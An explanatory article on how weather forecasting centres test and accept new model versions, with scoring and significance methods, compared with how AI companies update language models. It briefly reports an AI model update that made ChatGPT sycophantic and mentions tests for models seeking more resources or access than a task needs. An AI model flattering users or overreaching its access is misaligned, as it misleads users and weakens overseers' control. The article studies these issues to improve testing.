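# What weather forecasting centres teach about replacing AI models in service

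## How weather centres and AI companies replace a model in service

Most weather forecasts for more than a few hours ahead start with a numerical model, a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere will change from an estimate of its present state. A few public centres run such models for the whole globe several times a day. National weather services, airlines, energy companies and phone apps build their own forecasts and warnings on the output. The centres keep improving their models and typically switch all these users to a new version every year or two. The version that users currently receive is the model in service (meteorologists call it the operational model), and the new version that might replace it is the candidate. Before a candidate can go into service, it has to pass an acceptance gate, which is a set of tests followed by a decision on whether to make the switch.

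Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, make the same kind of switch more often. A new version can do better on average but worse at something the old one did well, which engineers call a regression. It can also show behavioural drift, meaning that it acts differently, for example by flattering people more, whether or not its test scores change. Could AI companies use gates like the weather centres', and which changes in behaviour would the standard tests of language models miss?

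### From observations to a scored forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for 35 member and co-operating states. Its forecasts start from measurements, and it receives about 800 million of them a day. About 60 million remain for the forecasting system after quality control, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The satellites measure radiation, and software infers temperature and humidity from it.

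Data assimilation turns observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The system takes a short forecast from its previous run as a first guess, compares it with the new observations, and adjusts it to fit them while keeping it consistent with the laws of physics. The result, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. The next forecast starts from the analysis, and a short piece of that forecast becomes the next first guess, as ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes. This complicates replacing the model, because its own forecasts feed the analysis, so a new version changes its starting point as well as everything it calculates afterwards.

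Centres also run data assimilation over old observations, using one fixed version of the system, to produce a consistent record of past weather called a reanalysis. ECMWF's current reanalysis is ERA5. Its successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects the first instalment in late 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

The model starts from the analysis and steps forward in time. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), applies the laws of physics on a global grid with points 9 km apart. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the analysis can grow into a quite different weather pattern within days. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts. One starts from its best analysis, and for the other 50 it slightly alters the starting conditions and the model. If the 51 forecasts stay close together, the weather is fairly predictable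 that week.

Centres then turn the output into products, which are the maps, probabilities and data files that users receive. A new model version often changes these too. NOAA's *List of GFS Implementations* records the upgrades to the main US global model. Its entry for March 2021 lists new physics along with renamed files, a corrected unit for surface evaporation and deliveries that arrive some minutes later.

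The last step is verification, which means scoring the forecasts against what then happened. Centres take "what happened" either from observations or from a later analysis. A common score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ it is

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Suppose the noon temperature is 15 °C on three days running, and a model forecasts 14, 16 and 20 °C. The errors are −1, +1 and +5 °C. Their squares are 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, and the square root of that gives 3 °C. This is higher than the average size of the errors, about 2.3 °C, because squaring gives the largest error much more weight.

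A second model that forecasts 18 °C every day is wrong by 3 °C each time, so its RMSE is also 3 °C. A centre that replaced the first model with the second would see no change in this score, although all three forecasts would be different. Somebody who can tolerate a steady error but not an occasional large one would notice the change at once. Partly for this reason, centres use many scores besides RMSE, but any average over cases has the same weakness to some degree.

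### Who upgrades, and how often

In the United States, the National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), runs the Global Forecast System (GFS). The Weather Service's Environmental Modeling Center develops the GFS and proposes upgrades. ECMWF numbers the versions of its system and calls each one a cycle. Both centres now also run machine-learned forecast models, the AIFS in Europe and the AIGFS in the United States.

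| System | Type | Dates on which new versions entered service |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's IFS | Physics-based | 12 November 2024 (Cycle 49r1), 12 May 2026 (Cycle 50r1) |
| ECMWF's AIFS Single | Machine-learned | 25 February 2025 (v1), 27 August 2025 (v1.1), 12 May 2026 (v2) |
| US GFS | Physics-based | January 2015, May 2016, July 2017 (scheduled), June 2019, March 2021 (v16) |
| US AIGFS | Machine-learned | December 2025 (v1.0), 27 July 2026 (v1.1) |

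Physics-based models have usually stayed in service for one to two years before being replaced, but version 16 of the GFS had been in service for five years when the National Weather Service asked for public comments on a plan to move to version 17 that October (*Public Information Statement 26-29*, 2026). Machine-learned models have so far changed every six to nine months. That range comes from only three intervals, all in the systems' first two years, so it may reflect how new the systems are more than the technology itself.

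The gains from any one upgrade are modest. Cycle 49r1 improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and Haiden and Chevallier reported in *Forecast performance 2025* that this was the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. Large errors in ensemble forecasts of near-surface temperature and wind became about 10% less frequent in the northern extratropics. Precipitation forecasts improved by 0.5–1%, and scores for total cloud cover hardly changed. Even a very good candidate may therefore improve one quantity by a few percent and another not at all, and detecting such small differences takes careful testing. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF* (2018) describes how ECMWF tests changes separately and merges them in stages.

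### Machine-learned forecast models enter service

On 25 February 2025 ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into service beside the IFS. The AIFS is a neural network trained on records of how past weather developed, and it contains no equations of motion. Every six hours it takes the same initial conditions as the IFS and produces a forecast on a coarser grid, with points 28 km apart. It uses roughly a thousandth of the energy the IFS needs to make a forecast. ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

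*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training for version 1.1. In the first, the network learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, using ERA5 data for 1979–2022. In the second, it trains on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2022 and takes its own predictions as input until it reaches 72 hours. The model makes longer forecasts by repeating the six-hour step. The AIFS therefore depends on the physics-based IFS for both its training data and the starting point of every forecast. When ECMWF updated the IFS to Cycle 50r1 in May 2026, it adapted the AIFS to the change with further training and released both on the same day (ECMWF, 2026).

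The US service followed in December 2025 with the AIGFS, which NOAA built by further training GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. At the same time, NOAA launched an ensemble of machine-learned forecasts and a hybrid that pools this ensemble with the physics-based one. In initial testing, the hybrid consistently beat both ensembles, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

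These models make the weather centres' experience more relevant to AI companies than it was a few years ago. A neural network can go wrong in ways that a physics-based model does not. Before the AIFS entered service, its test version often forecast negative rainfall, and it sometimes forecast more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues prevented both errors by building limits into the network's final layer.

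A model can also score better on average but do worse at a specific task. Haiden and Chevallier found that the AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based IFS, and that it placed tropical cyclones much more accurately. But it tended to make the cyclones too weak, and its intensity errors were generally larger than the IFS's. Users who looked only at the track scores would not have seen this weakness.

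Part of the trouble comes from squared error, which ECMWF uses to train AIFS Single. If a model forecasts a sharp band of rain slightly to one side of where the rain falls, squared error penalises it twice, once for the rain that did not come and once for the rain it missed. A forecast of light rain over the whole area can have a lower error. Networks trained to minimise squared error therefore tend to smooth out their forecasts at longer range, and smooth forecasts have fewer extremes. The US National Weather Service had the same problem, and for AIGFS v1.1 it replaced the squared-error measure used in training. Its *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) credits the upgrade as a whole with less blurring and better forecasts of cyclone intensity.

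### How a deployed language model changes

A language model in service can change in four places. The most fundamental is the base model, the network that a company trains on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A new base model can change almost anything, including the system's knowledge. The closest equivalent in weather forecasting is probably the GFS upgrade of June 2019, which replaced the model's dynamical core, the part that computes the motion of the air.

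More often the company keeps the base model and redoes the post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on example responses written by people or by existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Changing the signals or their relative weights changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them, and evaluates the combination, similar to how ECMWF assembles a cycle.

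The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation. The company can change it quickly because the change requires no training. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt overnight to reduce the sycophancy that an update had caused. Restoring the earlier version of the model took about a day.

Finally, the serving software runs the finished network on the company's computers. It determines how the work is split among chips, how numbers are rounded and how the next word is picked from the network's probabilities. Changing this software can alter the answers even when the network stays the same.

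Whether customers can tell that a model has changed depends a good deal on how the company names its versions. For example, a company might sell a model called "Writer". If that name always points to the latest version, a customer's program may get different answers from one day to the next, even though the customer changed nothing. If the company also offers a fixed version, such as "Writer-2026-03-01", the customer can keep using it and test the next one before moving, a practice called version pinning. Pinning usually fixes the neural network, but whether it also fixes the serving software depends on the company.

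OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year without changing the model's name. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The National Weather Service also kept the name "GFS" when version 16 replaced version 15, but it gave the exact forecast run at which the model would change and published a long list of what would be different.

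ECMWF ran Cycle 50r1 alongside its predecessor for about twelve weeks before the switch, longer than the average gap between those GPT-4o updates. An AI company that copied the weather centres' timetable would have to update less often or test several candidates at once.

### What AI companies test before a switch

In early 2025, OpenAI first tested a candidate model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. Its benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Expert employees also spent time talking to the candidate to see whether anything felt wrong. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might try to do. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used these tests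 more to follow its overall progress than to stop a particular release.

OpenAI's last step was an A/B test, in which the company gives the candidate model to a small share of users, keeps the others on the model in service, and compares the two groups. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. For big launches, OpenAI also publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety testing. It may publish only a release note for an update between big launches.

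An AI company's checks before replacing a model look much like a weather centre's, with stored test cases, expert judgement and a trial under real conditions. They differ greatly in how results can be verified. Meteorologists can compare a forecast for Thursday with Thursday's weather, and although they may argue about which errors matter most, they have much less room to argue about what the temperature was. Most chatbot conversations have no comparable record to check the replies against. OpenAI treats its benchmarks as a proxy for usefulness, and a thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, not that the reply was good for them.

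## Testing a candidate on past weather

Weather centres archive their observations, so they can test a candidate on days whose weather they already know. In a retrospective run, the candidate takes in the old observations in the order they arrived, builds its own analysis from them, and makes forecasts without any information from later dates. The centre then compares the candidate's errors with those of the model in service on the same dates. ECMWF can cover a summer and a winter this way in about two months.

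Satellite instruments have systematic errors, and the forecasting system estimates corrections for them that take months to settle. ECMWF therefore starts a test from an earlier experiment in which the corrections have already settled. Otherwise, the early results would partly reflect corrections that were still changing.

### From a hundred changes to one candidate

A new cycle of ECMWF's physics-based model begins as about 100 separate changes by individual scientists and small teams. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes how five stages of research testing turn them into one candidate.

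Scientists first test their own changes however they like. Automated checks catch broken code by running the model for a few time steps on a very coarse grid, which takes seconds. The scientists also estimate how much computing the change needs. If it needs more than they planned, they have to find savings or argue for the extra computing.

Next they compare each change with a control, a run of the existing system over the same dates. ECMWF makes the controls centrally, so every experiment differs from the same baseline only in the change under test. These tests are much smaller than the live system. The single forecast uses a grid about three times as coarse. The test ensemble has 21 members instead of 51 and starts a forecast every eight days instead of twice a day.

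Teams then merge the roughly 100 changes by theme into ten packages or fewer and test each package. They also test a change at full resolution if it might increase the amount of computation by more than about 2%, or if they expect it to behave differently on a finer grid.

In the fourth stage, ECMWF adds packages to the new cycle step by step and tests each intermediate version against the summer and winter controls. If the scores fall after a step, the scientists know where to start looking for the cause. ECMWF waits until the build is complete before testing it at the live system's resolution, over one summer and one winter.

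The order follows from the costs, which Buizza and colleagues give in node-hours (one node of the supercomputer working for one hour) per day:

| Research test | Node-hours per day | Live equivalent | Share of live cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, coarse grid | 88 | 1,303 | 7% |
| Ensemble of 21, coarse grid | 485 | 5,277 | 9% |
| Single forecast, full resolution | 759 | 1,303 | 58% |
| Ensemble of 51, full resolution | 4,838 (estimate) | 5,277 | 92% |

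For the ensemble alone, testing 100 changes separately at full resolution would take about 92 times as much computing as running the live ensemble. A full-resolution test forecast takes somewhat less computing than a live one because it doesn't have to finish by a deadline.

### Why good changes can make a bad candidate

Suppose a model's forecasts are 1 °C too cold. One scientist improves how the model represents clouds, another improves how it represents soil, and each change warms the forecasts by 1 °C. Either change alone removes the error, but a version with both is 1 °C too warm. Real models contain many errors that partly cancel, so correcting one can also expose another.

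Something like this happened in Cycle 49r1. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the cycle's weaker results in the tropics to interactions between changes. ECMWF estimates how far to trust its first guess by running data assimilation many times with small variations and measuring how much the results differ. Cycle 49r1 moved this calculation to a finer grid and also introduced a new way of representing the model's own uncertainty. Both changes altered the differences by amounts that varied from place to place, which in turn changed the analysis. To compensate, the scientists reduced the estimated errors of the first guess by 16%.

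Sometimes the full-resolution test finds a problem late. *The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes how tests of Cycle 43r3 ran into problems in December 2016 and January 2017. The scientists had to revise changes they had already merged, and the cycle entered service in July 2017, about three months late. Testing caught the problems before the cycle entered service, but a fault is much harder to find among 100 merged changes than in one.

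The tests that used less computing power had known gaps in 2018. Tests on a coarse grid could miss problems that appear only at full resolution. The small ensembles used to start from the analyses of the model in service, so they couldn't show what would happen once the candidate produced its own analyses. ECMWF added tests for this with Cycle 46r1. It tested the ensemble of data assimilations only at the end. Buizza and colleagues considered this too risky and proposed testing a ten-member version at earlier stages. ECMWF didn't test some products, such as simulated satellite images, until all the research testing was over, and errors in such products had occasionally reached users.

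A fault can pass even the full set of tests. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) describes one in the starting conditions of Cycle 49r1's ensemble. ECMWF starts the ensemble from varied analyses, which it shifts so that they centre on its best analysis. The finer grid in Cycle 49r1 produced deeper tropical cyclones, and after the shift some ensemble members began with a storm that had two centres. A coarse-grid test would probably not have shown this, because its cyclones would have been shallower. Cycle 50r1 shifts only the large-scale patterns.

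ECMWF still uses the same sequence of phases, but the system has grown since 2018. The live ensemble's grid spacing went from 18 km to 9 km in Cycle 48r1. Buizza and colleagues assumed that the computing needed rises with the cube of the resolution. By that rule, a full-resolution ensemble test now needs about eight times as much computing, before any savings from faster code. The single forecast is now the ensemble's unaltered member, called the control forecast. The steps after the research phase also take longer. About five months passed between ECMWF declaring Cycle 50r1 ready in September 2025 and starting the final test phase in February 2026, compared with about two in the 2018 process. ECMWF also applies the scorecard, its main summary of a candidate's results, to machine-learned models. *Scorecard* for AIFS Single v2 compares that model with version 1.1 over January to March 2026.

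### Two scores on the scorecard

Scorecards usually pair the RMSE, which reflects the size of the errors, with the anomaly correlation, which measures whether the forecast has the right pattern. An anomaly is the difference from the normal value for the place and time of year. If fᵢ is the forecast anomaly at point i, aᵢ the anomaly that occurred, and f̄ and ā their averages over the area, the common form of the score is

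ACC = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

An anomaly correlation of 1 means the forecast pattern matches the observed one perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Suppose three towns are 2 °C colder than normal, exactly normal, and 2 °C warmer than normal. A forecast of −1, +1 and +3 °C relative to normal is 1 °C too warm everywhere, so its RMSE is 1 °C. Its anomaly correlation is still 1, because subtracting the averages removes the shared error. A model can therefore improve on one score while getting worse on the other. ECMWF has used the anomaly correlation since 1981 to track its long-term progress, by recording how many days ahead it can forecast before the score drops below 0.8.

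An ensemble needs a score that takes account of its spread as well. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole range of forecasts with the one value that occurred. Formally, it takes the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value, and integrates it over all possible values. For an ensemble with members x₁ to xₘ and an observed value y, this equals

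CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second average runs over all pairs, including each member with itself. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is just the size of its error.

One ensemble forecasts 14 and 18 °C, and another forecasts 15 and 17 °C. If the temperature is 16 °C, the wide ensemble scores 1 and the narrow one scores 0.5. If it is 20 °C, the wide one scores 3 and the narrow one 3.5. Narrowing an ensemble thus improves its score when its centre is right but worsens it when the centre is far off. Both ensembles have the same average, so a score that uses only the average is the same for both.

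### Reading the Cycle 50r1 scorecard

Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, compared the candidate with Cycle 49r1 in more than 420 control forecasts that started between 1 May 2024 and 14 July 2025. They present the results on a scorecard. Each row is a quantity, such as temperature at a given pressure level, rain or wave height, and the columns give two scores each for the northern extratropics, the southern extratropics and the tropics. Half of the card checks the forecasts against analyses, and the other half checks them against observations. Each cell contains a line of symbols covering the forecast days, blue where the candidate is better and red where it is worse, with different symbols for 50%, 95% and 99.7% confidence. A second card covers the ensemble, with more than 117 start dates.

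Both cards are mostly blue. The largest gain, up to 15%, was in forecasts of the winds high above the equator that switch between easterly and westerly every year or so. Forecasts of tropical temperatures and winds at 850 and 250 hPa (about 1.5 and 10 km up) improved by up to 7%, but forecasts of humidity at 250 hPa got about 2% worse.

Chevallier and colleagues presented a newer evaluation in early 2026, shortly before the switch. Some of its figures differ noticeably:

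| Quantity | Polichtchouk and colleagues, autumn 2025 | Chevallier and colleagues, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover and dewpoint | 1–2% better | 1–5% better (ensemble) |
| Height of the 50 hPa level | Up to 15% worse | 0.5–1% worse (control forecast, RMSE) |
| Tropical temperature at 2 metres | 1–2% worse | 1–5% worse (ensemble) |
| Rain and 10-metre wind, ensemble CRPS | Up to 3% worse | 1–3% worse |

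The 50 hPa level is the height, around 20 km, at which the air pressure has fallen to 50 hPa. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so a small change in the average temperature below moves the whole level up or down. Cycle 50r1's new description of the average amount of dust and other particles in the air caused such a shift. In the newer evaluation, the anomaly correlation for this height improved by 1% while the RMSE got slightly worse, much as in the example of the three towns. Chevallier and colleagues don't explain why the loss is so much smaller than the earlier "up to 15%". It may be partly because "up to" refers to the worst region and forecast day.

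The loss of accuracy in tropical temperature forecasts matters more to people on the ground. The new physics made forecasts over land slightly colder than the observations, and ECMWF put the cycle into service anyway.

Rain and wind are harder to judge. The RMSE of the ensemble average improved by 1–2% for both, but the CRPS got up to 3% worse. Most of the loss for wind comes from a deliberate 15% cut in the ensemble's spread. A weather station measures the wind at one spot, while the model forecasts an average over a grid cell 9 km wide, so the measurements vary more than the forecast quantity. An ensemble with too much spread can cover this extra variation by accident and get a better CRPS. When Polichtchouk and colleagues allowed for the difference, the loss for wind nearly disappeared and the loss for rain halved. The remaining loss for rain was real. Cycle 50r1 produces about 1% more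 rain overall and too much light rain in particular, although it forecasts falls of more than 10 mm a day better than before.

ECMWF cut the spread to correct a fault in the previous upgrade, Cycle 49r1. That upgrade had improved the CRPS for winter wind in the northern hemisphere by 12% one day ahead, partly by increasing the spread, and had improved the CRPS and the anomaly correlation in 73% of the ensemble comparisons. Haiden and colleagues report that, after the release, some ensemble members were found to be giving rather extreme wind scenarios. Because the change that caused this had looked like a clear gain on the scorecard, undoing part of it looked like a loss. An AI company that adjusts its model to raise a user rating could have the same difficulty if the adjustment introduces a fault, because correcting the fault may lower the rating.

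### Why ECMWF accepts losses

According to Buizza and colleagues, a cycle is ready if it improves the forecasts, makes the simulated Earth system more realistic or adds useful products. ECMWF considers all three, but a cycle with little or no effect on the scores can still go into service if it prepares for later improvements. Section heads in the research department decide what passes the early stages, the department's full management team decides in the later stages, and the forecast department makes the final decision.

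Centres accept some worse scores mainly because development would otherwise stall. A scorecard covers hundreds of combinations of quantity, region and forecast day, and hardly any candidate will match or beat the current model on all of them. A scientifically sound change can also worsen scores by removing one of two errors that used to cancel each other out, and the scores stay worse until somebody fixes the other error.

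A more realistic model sometimes has a worse RMSE, because squared error favours smooth forecasts. In a related case, Cycle 50r1 increased the RMSE for ocean wave period but improved the anomaly correlation. The old version blocked waves completely where sea ice was dense, while the new one lets them continue and weaken inside the ice. The RMSE rose because the model now has waves there.

ECMWF gives its own scientists the full set of scores, and tells forecast users mainly about changes they are likely to notice from day to day. It chose not to combine the scores into a single weighted index and pass a candidate if the total went up. An index would make the decision simpler, but it can "skew priorities and hide the complexities" of what has changed. For Cycle 50r1, a large weight on the 50 hPa height could have turned a good upgrade into a failure, and a small weight on tropical temperature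 would have hidden a loss that people in the tropics might notice. Developers also tend to work on whatever has the most weight.

Buizza and colleagues call acceptance a judgement and give no figure for how large a loss would be too large, so outsiders can read the scorecard but can't work out from it whether a candidate should have passed. An AI company that adopted the method unchanged could justify almost any release by pointing to the scores that improved. A fixed limit on losses in a few especially important scores would prevent that without reducing the scorecard to one number.

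### Scoring a model against its own analysis

Observations are sparse over oceans and near the poles, so centres often treat the analysis as the truth when scoring forecasts. But a candidate's own short forecasts feed into its analysis, so the candidate can change the standard its forecasts are scored against.

Suppose a short forecast supplies a first guess of 18 °C for a place and a thermometer there reads 20 °C. The old system gives both equal weight, so its analysis is 19 °C, and the forecast appears to be wrong by 1 °C when measured against that analysis. The candidate gives the thermometer three quarters of the weight, so its analysis is 19.5 °C, and the same forecast appears to be wrong by 1.5 °C. The apparent error rises by half even though the forecast is identical and the new analysis is closer to the measurement. A system that ignored the thermometer would have an analysis of 18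 °C and an apparent error of zero.

The effect is strongest in the first couple of days outside the tropics and can last longer in the tropics. When a candidate changes the weight given to observations, Buizza and colleagues therefore want its forecasts also compared with observations or an independent analysis. They look at the medium range as well, since a better analysis should lead to better forecasts several days later.

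Observations also have problems. Weather stations cluster on populated land, so a plain average over stations barely reflects the oceans. For Cycle 45r1, buoy measurements of waves seemed to contradict satellite measurements because the buoys were concentrated in certain areas. Allowing for measurement errors can even change which version looks better. None of these standards is fully reliable, but a result that holds against several is unlikely to come from a flaw in one.

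Language model testing has a similar problem. If a company uses a model closely related to the candidate to decide which answers are right, the two may share mistakes, and the score will count those mistakes as correct answers.

### Reforecasts and rare events

One summer and one winter contain only a few severe storms. ECMWF adds more cases with reforecasts, in which the candidate forecasts the weather of past decades. A reforecast starts from an existing reanalysis, whereas a retrospective run rebuilds every analysis with the candidate's own data assimilation. Skipping that step makes it practical to cover many years but leaves the candidate's data assimilation untested.

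Some products depend on reforecasts even after the switch. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index shows how unusual a forecast is compared with what the model normally predicts for that place and season. Those normal predictions differ between versions, so ECMWF has to build a new baseline with each cycle. If a new version produces more light rain than the old one, for example, comparing its forecasts with the old version's climate would make ordinary drizzle look unusual.

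In 2018 the live reforecasts for the monthly range covered 20 years and ran twice a week with 11 members, using about as much computing as 33,000 15-day forecasts a year. To test a candidate, ECMWF used 28 years but only four start dates in each. This needed about a thirtieth of the computing and took around two weeks to evaluate. The test of Cycle 50r1 used ten members and started on the first of every month from 1994 to 2021, for a total of 336 start dates. It showed improvements in the ocean and the stratosphere, but little effect on the main weather patterns over Europe and the Atlantic.

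Buizza and colleagues score a candidate on all dates, including quiet ones on which a false alarm could occur, because a model that forecast a hurricane every day would do very well on a test made up entirely of hurricanes. They also check whether a result from a few extreme storms holds for a larger number of similar but weaker ones. Case studies are still useful because the average can hide an effect on rare events, and a forecaster who looks at a single map may see what went wrong.

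### Three years of past weather in the United States

The US centre chose much longer retrospective runs. *GDAS/GFS V13.0.0 Upgrades for 2016* (Tallapragada, 2016) reported results from 34 months of retrospective and real-time forecasts for the GFS upgrade of May 2016. The team ran several seasons separately and added 15 days around Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012, before the main test period. The new version forecast Sandy's track about as well as the old one.

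The scorecard for these runs compared the forecasts with the model's own analyses. The data assimilation also made smaller corrections to the first guess than before, which could mean either that the first guess was better or that the observations had less influence. The team therefore compared the forecasts with balloon and aircraft measurements as well. Most of those comparisons also improved, which makes a better first guess the more likely explanation. Forecasts of upper-stratosphere temperatures and of whether it would rain at all got worse, while forecasts of moderate rain improved. The team recommended the upgrade despite these losses.

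Version 15, with its new dynamical core, needed even more testing. Yang (2018), in *GDAS/GFS V15.0.0 Upgrades for Q2FY2019*, describes six initial sets of runs covering May 2015 to May 2018. These runs showed that the new model made hurricanes too weak. The developers switched the forecasts to a different method of calculating how the wind carries air and moisture, and reran all the past hurricane seasons. In total, the tests covered 2,000 days with four start times a day.

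The new method made the forecast hurricanes stronger, and the team's experiments found no harm to other scores. But evaluators who looked at the forecast maps noticed that the model occasionally produced small low-pressure systems that didn't exist. Atlantic track forecasts were better on average for the first five days, but the National Hurricane Center reported that they were worse for storms that were already hurricanes when the forecast began. The track matters most for these storms, yet the decline didn't show in the average, even over three years of forecasts.

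Yang asked for approval because the benefits outweighed the known problems, but warned that more than three years of runs for every upgrade was becoming unsustainable. The centre lacked the computers and staff for it, and the practice was delaying improvements. Yang argued that shorter intervals between upgrades would let the centre correct some of the remaining faults sooner. Version 15 entered service in June 2019, almost five months late.

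## How many cases it takes to tell a better model from a lucky one

A typical change to ECMWF's forecasting system moves the main medium-range scores by about 0.5%. Buizza and colleagues warn that it can take up to six months of forecasts to establish a difference that small, which is why the standard tests combine three months of summer with three of winter. The atmosphere is chaotic, so either of two versions will win on some days by luck, which takes a long time to average out.

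Language models have the same problem, because they can answer the same question differently each time and a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Most of the statistical methods used for weather forecasts apply directly to them.

### An upgrade that changed nothing

Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, measured how much forecast scores can differ by chance. Geer ran three versions of ECMWF's system over the same two and a half years, making 1,885 forecasts with each. The first was a control, and the second left out one of seven satellite instruments that measure air temperature. The third, the "noise" run, was scientifically identical to the control, but the computer added up a few numbers in a different order. This changed the rounding very slightly, and chaos amplified the differences.

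Over the whole period, removing the instrument raised the error in five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa level (about 5.5 km up) by 0.18 m in the northern hemisphere, or roughly 0.5%. The noise run had no detectable effect. Geer then split the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, about a month each. In nine blocks, removing the instrument seemed to make no difference or to help slightly. The noise run's monthly results ranged from 0.4 m better than the control to 0.7 m worse. A scientist who tested only in the worst month and didn't check for significance would have concluded that reordering a sum made forecasts 2% worse.

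Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did much the same with language models by putting the same questions to the same model twice. One set of 180 questions tested whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. Two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A 3-point change between versions on such a test would therefore be little reason to think the model's behaviour had changed.

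### Paired differences and correlated days

In Geer's control run, the five-day forecast error reached 65 m in winter and sometimes fell to 20 m in summer. Comparing one version's winter with another's summer would mostly measure the difference between seasons. Centres therefore run both versions on the same dates, subtract one error from the other, and average these paired differences.

The differences between the control and the run without the instrument had a standard deviation of 1.76 m. The standard error, the typical error of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. Here it is 1.76/√1,876, or about 0.04 m, so the loss of 0.18 m is more than four standard errors from zero. By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by luck alone 5% of the time.

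Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, recommend comparing two scores by calculating a confidence interval for their difference. This is more powerful than the common practice of checking whether the two scores' separate intervals overlap. Suppose two independent scores differ by 3 points and each has a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals overlap, but the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the difference is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. Pairing the scores by day usually reduces the standard error further, because days that are hard to forecast are hard for both versions.

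All this assumes that each day brings new information. Weather patterns last for several days, so a version that does well on Monday may do well on Tuesday for the same reason. If the correlation between one day and the next is r, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then n forecasts carry as much information as

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 180 daily forecasts are worth 180 × 0.5/1.5 = 60. Anyone who treated them as 180 would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

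Pairing removes most of this correlation too. Geer found a day-to-day correlation of 0.6 in the raw errors but only 0.07 in the paired differences. By the formula, 180 daily forecasts are worth 45 independent ones in the first case and about 156 in the second. Forecasts started 12 hours apart are more alike, and Geer recommends widening their confidence intervals by 22%. Using both forecasts each day is still quicker than using one:

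| Change in five-day score | Forecasts needed, two a day | Days of weather |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 14 |
| 1% | 108 | 54 |
| 0.5% | 424 | 212 |
| 0.25% | 1,690 | 845 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many forecasts. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are the number of forecasts needed for a *measured* change of that size to be significant. A real improvement of 0.5% will measure less than 0.5% about half the time, so 424 forecasts give only an even chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, a centre needs about twice as many, or about 14 months of weather. Geer acknowledged that if everyone at ECMWF followed the recommended sample sizes unthinkingly, the supercomputer would be too congested for anyone to get work done.

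### Many comparisons at once

ECMWF's scorecard for the high-resolution forecasts of Cycle 41r2 has more than 90 rows. It marks a difference as significant if the confidence interval excludes zero. With 95% intervals, about one comparison in 20 would pass that test even if the new cycle were no different from the old one.

A model's scores are far from independent, because a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place gets the pressure, wind and temperature wrong together. Geer estimated that the main medium-range scores outside the tropics amount to only about four independent tests, one for each hemisphere in each of two time ranges. At the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false result in N independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. With four tests per experiment, that chance is 19% for one experiment, 34% for two and 46% for three.

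Improvement over several consecutive forecast days is also weak evidence, because a forecast that is better than another on day 5 will probably be better on day 6. Even the noise run produced consistent "improvements" over three or four forecast days.

The usual remedy is to require a higher confidence level for each test. To keep the overall chance of a false result at 5% across 12 independent tests, each needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/12), or 99.6%. This requires a larger sample, and correcting for just four tests takes about 60% more forecasts to establish the same change.

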